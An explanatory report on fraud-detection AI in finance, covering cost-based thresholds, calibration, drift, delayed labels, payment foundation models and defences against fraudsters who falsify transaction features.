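# Reliability of AI decision systems under incomplete information and changing tactics: cases from finance

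## How an automated decision is made on incomplete information

An AI decision system in finance is software that estimates how likely an event is, such as fraud or a loan default, and then acts on the estimate. Card issuers use these systems to approve or block payments, lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, and banks use them to flag transfers that may be money laundering. The software has only some of the relevant information, such as a payment's amount, merchant and device, but not the payer's intentions. Fraudsters and ordinary customers also react to its decisions, so a system that worked at launch can fail a year later even if its code hasn't changed. A claim that such a system is reliable means little without stated limits, conditions and a time period.

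Finance is the main case to study because firms there count their losses. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, across 4.06 million cases, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which draws on returns from the trade body's members. Decisions are also frequent. People paid about 111 billion times in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Fraudsters also earn money by adapting, so they have a reason to look for the weak spot in every new control.

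*Intelligent financial system*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), argues that AI has an advantage over people where data are digital and plentiful and feedback is fast. Finance has the data, but its feedback is not always fast. UK Finance notes that some victims of investment and romance scams take years to realise what happened.

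### From evidence to action

In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) draw on their work at Microsoft to describe how software usually checks an online card payment for fraud. The software starts with features, which are recorded facts about the payment such as the product, the price and the type of device. A model trained on past payments uses these to calculate a score, which is the probability that the payment is fraudulent or a number representing that probability. The system compares the score with a threshold, then approves the payment, rejects it or passes it to a person. This typically takes between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. If the software runs out of time, the payment generally goes through.

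The true answer for a past case, called its label, becomes known only after the decision, if at all. The best evidence for a label is usually a chargeback, the claim that follows when a cardholder disputes a payment, but it can take weeks or months to reach the merchant. A human reviewer's verdict arrives within minutes or hours but is partly a matter of judgment. The system's own rejections are recorded immediately, but Mao and colleagues advise care with them because they only repeat the model's output. A blocked payment can never produce a chargeback, so unless the customer complains, nobody may find out whether the block was right.

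### The cost-based threshold

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the system blocks it, there is a 1 − *p* chance of having turned away an honest customer, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If the system lets it through, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper whenever (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm is smaller than *p* × the cost of a miss. Rearranged, the rule is to block when

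*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs 5 and a miss costs 95, the threshold is 5/100, or 5%. At that probability, either choice has an expected cost of 4.75.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If the threshold is a 5% chance of fraud, 19 out of 20 payments at that threshold are legitimate.

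Costs also differ between payments. In one of Elkan's examples, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%. The threshold falls to about 15% for $100 and just under 4% for $1,000. A bank that applied the $100 threshold to every payment would refuse too many small payments and approve too many large ones.

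### Rare frauds, many alerts

If 2,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, the base rate, or the share of all cases that are of the kind sought, is 0.2%. A detector with 90% recall catches 90% of the frauds, which gives 1,800 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 998,000 honest payments, it raises 9,980 false alerts. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is then only about 15%.

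The figure is low because honest payments outnumber frauds by 499 to 1, not because the detector is faulty. A small error rate on so many honest payments produces more alerts than a high success rate on so few frauds. The alerts are still worth having because, given the costs above, the detector's mistakes cost 68,900 per million payments, compared with 190,000 if the bank approved everything. Accuracy alone would favor approving everything, which is right 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the detector.

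If the fraudsters change tactics and recall drops to 60%, true alerts fall to 1,200 and precision to about 11%. Missed frauds rise from 200 to 800, and the cost of mistakes rises to 125,900. Yet the total number of alerts the fraud team sees each morning falls only from 11,780 to 11,180. The 600 extra missed frauds are among the approved payments, and the team may not find them for weeks, until cardholders dispute them.

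Real base rates are lower still. The EBA and ECB counted 17.06 million fraudulent card payments in 2024, or 0.015% of the total. For remote card payments, such as those made online, the rate was 0.068%. The table shows how the same imaginary detector would perform at those rates.

| Per million payments | Frauds | Caught | Missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 0.2%, recall 90% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 9,980 | 15.3% |
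| Base rate 0.2%, recall 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 9,980 | 10.7% |
| Remote card payments (0.068%), recall 90% | 680 | 612 | 68 | 9,993 | 5.8% |
| All card payments (0.015%), recall 90% | 150 | 135 | 15 | 9,999 | 1.3% |

At the fraud rate for all card payments, a false-alarm rate of 1% would make 74 of every 75 alerts false. Screening those payments requires a much lower false-alarm rate.

### Calibration

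A 5% threshold only makes sense if about 5% of the payments scored at 5% are fraudulent. A model is calibrated when every score matches the actual fraud rate among payments given that score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical prediction, defines calibration as P(Y = 1 | s(x)) = s(x), where s(x) is the score for a case with features x, and Y = 1 means that the event happened.

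Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. A model could rank every payment correctly from safest to riskiest while producing probabilities that are all twice as high as they should be. It would score very well on any test of ranking, but a cost-based threshold applied to those probabilities would block far too many payments.

The way engineers train fraud models can make the models overstate the probability of fraud. Because fraud is rare, engineers may add fraudulent examples to the training data or drop honest ones. Elkan proved a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another, assuming that fraudulent payments look the same at both base rates and that honest payments do too. It multiplies the odds of fraud by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. If half the training examples are fraudulent but the true base rate is 0.2%, a score of 95% corresponds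 to a probability of about 3.7%, which is below the 5% threshold.

A model's calibration can also worsen after launch. If the base rate of fraud doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% and nothing else changes, a payment that the model scores at 5% now has a 9.5% chance of being fraudulent. The 5% threshold is still correct, but the scores are now too low, so every payment scored between roughly 2.6% and 5% goes through even though blocking it would cost less.

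*A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) compares the cost of decisions made with a fixed threshold about unreliable test failures in database software. With uncalibrated scores, the cost was 765 when the data was split by time and 1,225 when the model moved to a different workload. Some of that gap may reflect harder cases in the new workload, so it is a rough guide to what a bank should expect. Calibrated scores typically lowered the cost.

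### Drift and its causes

Drift is a change over time in the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of features x and true answer y occurs. This distribution is the product of P(x), how common each kind of payment is, and P(y | x), how likely a payment of that kind is to be fraudulent.

When only P(x) changes, the mix of payments is different but each kind of payment carries the same risk as before. Researchers call this virtual drift, and a bank can detect it without labels (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). Real drift is a change in P(y | x), which means that the same features now carry a different risk. The features alone may not reveal this change, so a bank may have to wait for chargebacks to detect it.

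Honest customers cause a good deal of drift when their buying habits change. Mao and colleagues mention promotions, advertising and new products, any of which can change what people buy within days. A model trained on last month's data may then flag a purchase that was unusual last month but is now ordinary.

Some shocks come from outside the market. When the Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020, more than a third reported that the Covid pandemic had harmed their machine-learning models' performance, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. That figure does not show how much worse the models became. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* recommended more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation.

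Drift that fraudsters cause on purpose is called adversarial adaptation. Mao and colleagues write that fraudsters constantly test a detection system and place many more orders once they find a loophole, so the base rate of fraud can jump. Adaptation in British card fraud has been slower. After banks introduced one-time passcodes, criminals began tricking customers into revealing them. Thefts also became more numerous and smaller, with the average loss per card-fraud case falling from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, according to UK Finance. A model trained to detect large thefts would have processed fewer of them each year.

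Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that changes in data can look alike in the joint distribution but need different responses because their causes differ. A surge in late-night orders for games consoles, for example, could come from a sale or a batch of stolen cards. Retraining the model to accept such orders would be sensible during a sale, but if the cards were stolen, it would let through costly fraud.

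*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "performative drift" for changes caused by a model's own predictions, and notes that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish these from other changes. Fraudsters who abandon the tactics a detector flags create a self-defeating loop, in which catching one kind of fraud makes that kind rarer. The paper proposes an experiment that ignores the model for a share of cases and assigns predictions by a fixed pattern, then swaps the pattern and checks whether similar cases become more or less common in response. The method worked well on simulated data, with false detections in at most 20% of runs where no such loop existed. To try it on live payments, a bank would have to approve some that its own model scores as fraudulent, and its risk committee would probably be reluctant to allow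 this.

### Agents, human review and layered controls

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions. Software that blocks a card without human approval narrowly fits this definition. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, a system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the more distant its goals are, and the less humans are involved. Newer agents combine a large language model, which is trained to predict and produce text, with planning, memory and access to software tools. They can run code, search the web or place a trade. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经 (2026) reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* that 80% of firms responding to a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used AI agents, and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire.

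In human review, a person checks a system's decisions before or after they take effect. A reviewer may hold a suspicious order until it has been checked, or a customer-service agent may overturn a rejection after the customer calls. Firms rarely send every decision to a person. An earlier Bank of England survey described "semi-autonomous" systems, which make a range of decisions alone and need human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. When the base rate of fraud is low, reviewers can spend most of their time on false alerts. At a precision of 15%, about 17 in 20 alerts concern honest customers.

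Layered controls are several different kinds of checks that an action must pass, or that can stop or undo it. European payments use a number of them. Strong customer authentication requires payers to prove their identity with at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. For remote payments, it also ties the resulting code to one amount and one payee. Verification of payee compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. There may also be a fraud score, backed up by a spending limit or a human reviewer. A chargeback returns the money after the payment has gone through.

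## Card fraud detection with late and selective feedback

A card fraud model has to learn from labels that arrive late, and those that arrive early cover an unrepresentative selection of payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, worked with the payment processor Worldline to study this problem. They described how a working detection system operates, then used more than 75 million online payments to test ways of retraining its model. The payments date from 2013 to 2015, so the figures are historical.

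### Five layers of control

The payment terminal first checks the PIN (if the card has a chip), the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. For an online payment, the terminal queries a server at the card issuer, which must answer within a few milliseconds. A request that fails any check is denied.

The system next applies blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements. These rules use only the facts available at the moment of payment, not the card's history. The real rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the realistic example of denying any internet payment on an unsecured website. Because blocking rules turn customers away on the spot, they must be quick to compute and raise very few false alarms. The system authorises every payment that passes.

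The other three layers act after authorisation. Software first adds features computed from the card's past, such as average spending, payments per day and the location of recent purchases. Scoring rules, which investigators also write by hand, then give high scores to suspicious combinations of features. One example rule gives a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after a purchase with the same card on another continent.

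The fourth layer is a statistical model trained on labelled payments. It weighs many features together, so it can find patterns that no investigator has thought of. Investigators can add a rule the day they notice a new fraud, but they can't edit the model, which changes only when engineers retrain it, usually once a day.

Investigators are the last layer of the fraud detection system. They receive a limited number of alerts, phone the cardholders and record whether each payment was fraudulent. When they find a fraud, they block the card immediately and usually check its other recent payments.

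This model raises an alert only after the money has left, so a correct alert mostly saves what the thief would have spent next. The cardholder can still say whether the payment was genuine, which is the one advantage of acting late over blocking.

### Fresh labels and delayed labels

Investigators' labels reach the model within a day, but they cover only the cards that the system ranked as riskiest. All other labels come later. Cardholders dispute payments they don't recognise when they get around to reading their statements. After a set number of days, the system counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

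Under that default, a fraud that the cardholder never notices enters the training data as an honest payment, and one disputed after the cut-off may too. A later cut-off makes the labels more accurate but more out of date.

Nobody can directly measure how well the model is working until the labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait the blind period. Quality checks then add further delay before regulated firms can use a retrained model. Fraudsters can exploit the delay by changing tactics while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones.

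If labels are late for reasons unrelated to the model or the true answer, an estimate of the model's performance is only out of date, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). But if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimate is biased, and collecting more labels in the same way won't correct it. Lenders face a severe form of this bias because applicants they refuse never get the chance to repay.

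In the card system, the model's scores determine which payments investigators label. Suppose thieves start making small purchases at petrol stations and the model gives these purchases low scores. Investigators don't see them and go on confirming the kinds of fraud that the model already detects. The petrol station frauds enter the training data only after cardholders complain.

The investigators' answers make up a very small share of the training data if all the labels are pooled, which is the obvious way to train the model. The 2014–15 data contain about 185,000 payments a day, so eight days of delayed labels cover roughly 1.5 million payments, including some 3,550 frauds. Seven days of investigators' answers cover only 700 cards. The same researchers had already warned about this in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015).

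A model trained on investigators' answers learns to tell fraud from honest payments that look like fraud, while one trained on delayed labels mostly learns to tell fraud from ordinary shopping. Fraud makes up about 1 in 400 of the delayed labels but can make up more than half of the investigators' answers when the alerts are accurate.

Investigators could reduce the bias by checking some payments at random, or by checking those the model classifies with the least confidence. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic for a working fraud team. Each call about a payment that is probably legitimate leaves a riskier one unchecked.

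### Averaging two models

Their remedy was to train one model on the investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then combine the two probabilities:

P(fraud | x) = α × P_answers(fraud | x) + (1 − α) × P_delayed(fraud | x)

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues set α, the weight on the model trained on investigators' answers, to 0.5. They also tried choosing the best weight for each day with hindsight, which no bank could do. These daily weights averaged about 0.52 and improved the results only slightly.

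Alerts come from the top of the ranking, where combined scores are close to 1, so a payment generally needs a high score from both models to trigger one. Scores of 0.99 and 0.50 average 0.745, which would probably be too low.

Both models are random forests, each of which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree is trained on all the available frauds and a random sample of legitimate payments, so that the legitimate payments don't greatly outnumber the frauds.

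The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and measured card precision, the share of those cards that were fraudulent. Two suspicious payments on one card count once, because one phone call can settle both.

Card precision also depends on how much fraud there is. If only 50 cards are fraudulent on a given day, even a perfect model can't score above 50% with 100 checks. The researchers therefore also report a normalised version, which divides the result by the highest possible score for that day. Finding 40 of those 50 cards gives a card precision of 40% and a normalised score of 80%. A fraud team can't calculate the normalised score on the same day because it doesn't yet know how many fraudulent cards it missed.

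### Results on payments from 2013 to 2015

The first dataset contains 21.8 million payments made between September 2013 and January 2014, and the second contains 54.8 million made between August 2014 and May 2015. All were online purchases by European cardholders, and about 0.2% were fraudulent. The researchers replayed the payments day by day, retraining the models daily and releasing the delayed labels after seven days.

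| Labels used for training | Card precision, 2013 | Card precision, 2014–15 | Ranking of all payments, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, averaged | 35% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' answers only | 32% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every payment of the past week (impossible in practice) | 25% | 30% | 0.96 |
| All available labels, pooled | 22% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21% | 25% | 0.94 |

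In 2014–15, pooling the labels led investigators to 25 fraudulent cards a day out of 100 checked, barely more than ignoring their answers altogether. Averaging two models raised this to 37, though most of the cards checked were still not fraudulent.

The last column shows the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest payment. The model trained only on investigators' answers was the worst of the five on this measure but the second best at choosing which cards to check. The imaginary model that knew every label from the past week ranked payments very well overall but was weaker at choosing cards, because most of its training data was ordinary shopping, which was little help in sorting the riskiest cases. A bank that used this measure to choose a model would have picked the wrong one for its investigators.

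Card precision varied widely from day to day, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for the averaged models in 2014–15. Much of this variation came from changes in the number of fraudulent cards. Precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, so a rise in precision can reflect more fraud rather than a better model.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tested the effect of a larger team. When investigators checked 300 cards a day instead of 100, the averaged models' normalised score on the 2013 data rose from 40% to 48%. The researchers suggest that companies could use such figures when deciding whether to hire more investigators. However, part of the gain is automatic, because on days with fewer than 300 fraudulent cards, the normalised score is the share of them that investigators found. Checking more cards from the same ranking can raise that share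 but not lower it.

### Retraining as payments change

A bank can retrain a model when a test detects a change in the data, which suits abrupt shifts, or on a fixed schedule, which suits gradual ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrained daily on a window of recent days.

Daily retraining on delayed labels alone improved card precision only a little. In a second set of tests, with a 15-day delay, a model that was never updated had a card precision of 23% in 2014–15, against 24% for one retrained every day. On the 2013 data, the figures were 20% and 24%. One sentence in the paper ranks the never-updated model higher, but the paper's results contradict it. The averaged models reached 38% on both datasets, so separating out the investigators' answers helped much more than retraining on old labels.

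To test a sudden change, the researchers built ten short streams of payments, each joining two nonconsecutive months. At the join, card precision fell by 7.7% for the averaged models and by 12.5% for the model trained on delayed labels alone. A precision of 40%, for example, would fall to about 37% and 35%, respectively. Shoppers' habits and fraudsters' methods both differ between months, so the experiment doesn't show how either system would cope if the only change were a new fraud tactic.

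Some of the change in card payments follows the calendar. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied in-person payments with Belgian cards over 92 days in spring 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a classifier to tell which day a payment came from. The easier it was to tell the two days apart, the more shopping had changed between them.

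The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays. An alarm that reacted to any change in payments could therefore go off every weekend. Adding the type of day to a fraud model's inputs helped only slightly. A combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, but fell in two of the five test weeks.

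### Why reweighting failed

Statisticians have a standard correction for training data that over-represent some cases, called importance weighting. Each labelled payment gets the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

where s = 1 means that the payment is among those that investigators labelled. The numerator is the overall chance of this, and the denominator is the chance for a payment with features x and true answer y. Suppose investigators label 1 payment in 1,000. A payment that had a 50% chance of being labelled gets a weight of 0.002, while one that had a 1% chance gets 0.1. Payments that investigators seldom check then count for more, which makes the sample resemble the whole stream.

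Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied these weights to the model trained on investigators' answers. Its card precision fell from 32% to 26% in 2014–15 and from 32% to 25% in 2013. They attribute the drop to the fact that investigators are most likely to check the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the weights were smallest for the payments the model most needs to judge correctly. They also had to use a different kind of random forest that accepts weights, which may explain some of the fall.

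The method did work in a control test in which the researchers drew the training payments at random from those above €500. Fraudulent and legitimate payments above that amount were therefore equally likely to be selected.

### Payment foundation models

Several large payment companies have since built foundation models for payments. These are large neural networks that first learn from payment histories without fraud labels and are then trained for a particular task on a smaller set of labelled payments. New payments are recorded every day, so most of the training no longer has to wait for chargebacks.

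In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network at Ant International, which handles payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and merchants. They split each customer's history into the oldest 60% of events and the newest 40%. The network reads the older part and must pick the matching summary of the newer part from several candidates.

If the other candidates come from random customers, the task is too easy because the network can match a busy past with a busy future. The researchers therefore choose candidates with similar payment counts, amounts and timing, so the network has to use finer habits, such as how often a customer switches cards. In a test on a wallet business with 10% of the available labels, the 0.5% of payments that the resulting model scored highest included 24.62% of all risky payments. With random candidates, the figure was 5.64%.

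The 10% sample contained only 76 examples of fraud or chargebacks. Even so, the model beat the same network trained from scratch on all 732. A bank might therefore need fewer new labels to adapt after fraudsters change tactics, although this experiment didn't test that.

Tactics can change within minutes. In one payment history, Ant's system rejected a first attempt and then a second that used a new card on the same device. A third attempt, with a different card and device, succeeded 120 seconds after the first. Daily retraining is far too slow to respond to this, but a model that takes recent payment attempts as input can treat the switching as a warning sign.

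### The Ant International trial

Ant International tested its new foundation model on live payments from 8 June to 14 October 2026. It randomly assigned about 28.2 million transactions, 30% of the platform's total, to three systems: the foundation model, a set of decision trees that Ant refits periodically, and another neural network already in use. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trial and gives a time limit of 250 milliseconds for a complete decision. Ant's model can therefore stop the payment it is scoring, unlike the statistical model in the Worldline system.

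Each system could intervene on only 0.5% of payments, because interventions inconvenience some honest customers. The trial had two stages on the merchant business where Ant compared the models most closely.

In Stage I, from 8 June to 2 August, the systems scored payments but didn't act on the scores. Ant then waited to see which payments were risky, meaning that they led to confirmed fraud or a chargeback. This avoided the selection problem, because the models' decisions didn't hide any outcomes. Few fraud teams would want to do this, since it meant letting through payments that the models scored as highly suspicious for eight weeks.

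In Stage II, from 3 August to 14 October, each system made real decisions under the same policies. Ant compared the systems' chargeback rates, meaning the value of chargebacks divided by the value of successful payments.

| System | Risky payments in top 0.5% of scores, Stage I | Change in chargeback rate, Stage II | Change in overall loss rate, all businesses tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodically refitted trees | 7.39% | baseline | baseline |
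| Existing neural network | 16.52% | −12.66% | −18.18% |
| Foundation model | 29.79% | −28.28% | −37.88% |

The foundation model found four times as many risky payments as the tree models within the same budget. In Stage II, its chargeback rate was 28.28% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.69% to 42.38%, so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain. The 37.88% reduction in losses covers all the payment businesses in the trial, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two columns.

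About 70% of risky payments still fell outside the foundation model's top 0.5%. A larger budget would catch more of them but would disturb more honest customers. The precision of the interventions follows from the other figures:

precision = recall × base rate / share of payments selected

The foundation model caught 29.79% of risky payments by selecting 0.5% of all payments, so risky payments were about 60 times as common among its selections as in the traffic as a whole. For the trees, they were about 15 times as common. If the base rate were 0.068%, the European rate for remote card payments, about 1 in 25 of the foundation model's interventions would be correct, compared with 1 in 100 for the trees. Ant's base rate may be quite different.

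The financial results include only outcomes recorded by 25 October. Payments from Stage II therefore had between 11 and 83 days to produce a chargeback, although chargebacks can take months. Random assignment should spread ordinary delays evenly across the three systems, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute level of losses. The comparison could still be wrong if frauds missed by one model tend to be discovered later than those missed by another.

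Ant also randomised by transaction rather than by customer, so a fraudster whom the foundation model rejected might have had the next attempt scored by a weaker system. That would shift losses to the weaker system's group and exaggerate the difference between the groups. If Ant used the foundation model for every payment, the fraudster would face it again on each retry.

It is also unclear which model produced the results. Han and colleagues' *TRIDENT-Seq* attributes them to a network with about 93 million parameters that uses only payment histories. Han and colleagues' *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* attributes the same results to a model with about 7 billion parameters that also uses details of the current payment and connections between users.

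In one of Ant's offline tests, a version that used only histories caught 4.25% of risky payments within the 0.5% budget, while the full model caught 10.08%. In the data from the merchant business, about 77% of payments had no earlier history. The trial is strong evidence that Ant's new system beat its old ones, but it is not strong evidence of which part of the design made the difference.

### Results from other companies

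Evidence from other companies is less direct. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model for Visa on transactions from a sample of about six billion, made by 30 million cardholders between 2020 and 2022. It scored 111% higher than Visa's deployed system at detecting abnormal behaviour. This was an offline result on an in-house measure that Visa doesn't disclose, and the company was still working towards full deployment. A version trained only for this task scored 96% higher than the deployed system, so most of the improvement didn't come from learning several tasks at once.

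JPMorgan has built a single model for fraud detection, payment authorisation and retries of failed payments. It improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% and fraud detection in ACH transfers, a type of US bank payment, by 27.4%, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026). The card figure is a maximum, so it does not show the typical gain.

*SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system that adapts as late labels arrive, without retraining its language model. The model assesses each payment using written rules, and a separate checking program adds or retires rules once enough confirmed outcomes have arrived. In a replay of past payments, the system caught more fraud than decision trees, including periodically retrained ones, while blocking the same number of payments. The replay couldn't show how fraudsters would have reacted, and payments that the system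 would have blocked still appeared in the later histories.

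## Fraudsters who falsify what the detector sees

Fraudsters can change some of the facts a detector relies on. They can split one large theft into several small ones, or buy an old account because new accounts look suspicious. The fraudulent payment then resembles an honest one in the data the model receives. This differs from hiding malicious text for a language model to read, and from borrowers changing their real habits to suit a lender's scoring rule.

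Methods for handling drift usually allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the model. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models that response by treating classification as a game.

### Classification as a game

The game has two players, a classifier and an adversary. The classifier labels each case as malicious or innocent, gaining from correct labels and losing from mistakes. It may also incur a loss for measuring some features. The adversary can alter malicious cases, with a loss for each change, and gains a fixed amount when a malicious case passes as innocent.

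The adversary does best by finding the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a case past the classifier, and making them only if they cost less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on spam email. Getting a message through was worth 20 to the spammer, and adding a word cost 1. A spammer would therefore add up to 20 innocent-looking words, but wouldn't disguise a message that needed 30.

A classifier with access to these costs can work backwards from the message that arrives, x′. The probability that a spam message arrives in this form is

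P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged. A message whose individual words all look innocent can still be suspicious, because many spam messages would become identical to it after the easiest disguise.

In a test on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter designed for the additions missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted one missed 164.

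The adapted filter had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the spammer's exact costs. The simulated spammer also assumed that the filter had not adapted. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the simulation never reached a stable outcome. Words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them, and then the same words looked innocent again.

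Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that computing one would generally be intractable, so they had each side respond to the other's last move.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, objected that defenders don't know an attacker's costs and beliefs. They proposed simulating many plausible attackers and finding the best disguise for each. If 300 of 1,000 simulated attackers would turn payment A into payment B, the classifier gives that disguise a probability of 0.3. In the 2004 version, the probability could only be 0 or 1.

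### How fraud differs from altered images

Most research on fooling machine-learning models has used images. The attacker changes the pixels so slightly that a person notices nothing, but the model mislabels the picture. Defences therefore tend to protect against small changes.

Fraudsters have no reason to keep their changes small. Investigators look at only a few of the most suspicious payments, so a strange payment succeeds if it passes the automatic checks. A fraudster can cut the amount by 90% or leave an account idle for six months.

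These changes take money or time, though. A six-month-old account at one payment company sells for about $42, twice the price of a new one. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) notes that each test of a card detector requires a stolen or cloned card, which the bank may block. By contrast, someone attacking an image model can often try thousands of pictures for almost nothing.

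Fraudsters also have an incomplete view of the detector's data. Many features summarise a card's past payments or recent fraud at a shop's terminal, which a thief usually can't see or control. Even an accepted payment is an unreliable sign of success, because an investigator may block the card later. This delayed feedback makes it hard for fraudsters, as well as banks, to learn from past fraud.

Since fraudsters want profit, a defence can work by making falsification too expensive, even if it remains possible.

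### The January 2023 attack and GAMER

In January 2023, fraudsters found flaws in the detector at one of the world's largest online payment companies and falsified their transactions to get past it. The company's loss rate doubled that month. Tan, Zhao and colleagues, from several universities and Ant Group, used the company's data to test a defence called GAMER. They presented their paper, *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. The paper doesn't name the company.

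GAMER sometimes ignores features that fraudsters can fake. If the detector uses a feature with probability *p*, a fraudster who fakes it pays the full cost but benefits only when the detector uses it. Faking stops being profitable when *p* × the gain equals the cost, so the rule is

*p* = min(1, cost of faking the feature / gain from faking it when the detector uses it)

If faking an account's age costs a fraudster $42 and would gain them $100, GAMER uses that feature 42% of the time. If the cost exceeds the gain, GAMER always uses the feature, because the fraudster has no reason to fake it.

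The system contains two models. The full model trains on every feature in the usual way. For the masked model, the system randomly hides features according to the rule above, both during training and when the model scores a payment. This training makes the masked model rely less on features that are easy to fake.

GAMER then compares the two scores. For genuine payments, they are usually close. If the gap is larger than it is for about 95% of the training payments, GAMER treats the payment as falsified and uses the masked model's answer. Otherwise, it uses the full model's answer. It also keeps the full model's answer whenever that model predicts fraud, because fraudsters fake features to avoid being caught.

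If ordinary business stayed the same, the 5% cut-off would flag about 5,500 of the company's 110,000 daily transactions as possibly falsified. GAMER wouldn't block them all. If the full model had passed a flagged transaction, GAMER would rely on a model with less information.

Using fewer features also gives fraudsters fewer ways to submit data unlike the training data. Suppose each training example covers a tenth of the range of every feature. With two features, it covers a hundredth of all possible combinations, but with six, it covers only a millionth. With hundreds of features, a fraudster has a huge number of unfamiliar combinations to try.

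### Working through the toy game

Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with one feature. A successful fraud earns $50 and faking the feature costs $4. If the detector ignores the feature, it misses 25% of frauds. If it uses the feature, it misses 20.71% when the feature is genuine and 37.59% when it is fake. The fraudster's expected profit in each case is:

| | Fraudster fakes the feature | Fraudster leaves it alone |
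|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | $14.795 | $10.355 |

The bottom-left figure, for example, is $50 × 0.3759 − $4.

If the detector uses the feature with probability *p*, the fraudster earns $(8.5 + 6.295*p*) by faking it and $(12.5 − 2.145*p*) by leaving it alone. Both equal about $11.48 when *p* = 4/8.44, or about 0.474, which matches GAMER's formula.

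Tan and colleagues report a probability of 0.4515 and a profit of $11.342, but these values are not an equilibrium. At that probability, the fraudster earns $11.34 by faking the feature and $11.53 by leaving it alone, so the fraudster would stop faking. The next table compares the detector's options, including adversarial training, which retrains the model on falsified examples with the correct labels.

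| Detector's policy | Fraudster's response | Fraudster's profit | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the feature | Always fake it | $14.80 | 37.6% |
| Always use it, after adversarial training | Always fake it | $14.41 | 36.8% |
| Never use it | Never fake it | $12.50 | 25.0% |
| Use it 47.4% of the time | Fake it about 25% of the time | $11.48 | 25.0% |
| Use it 45.15% of the time | Never fake it | $11.53 | 23.1% |

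Dropping the feature alone achieves more than two-thirds of the possible reduction in the fraudster's profit. At the true equilibrium, the random detector misses 25% of frauds, the same share as a detector that never uses the feature. The fraudster earns less against the random detector only because they waste $4 on about a quarter of attempts.

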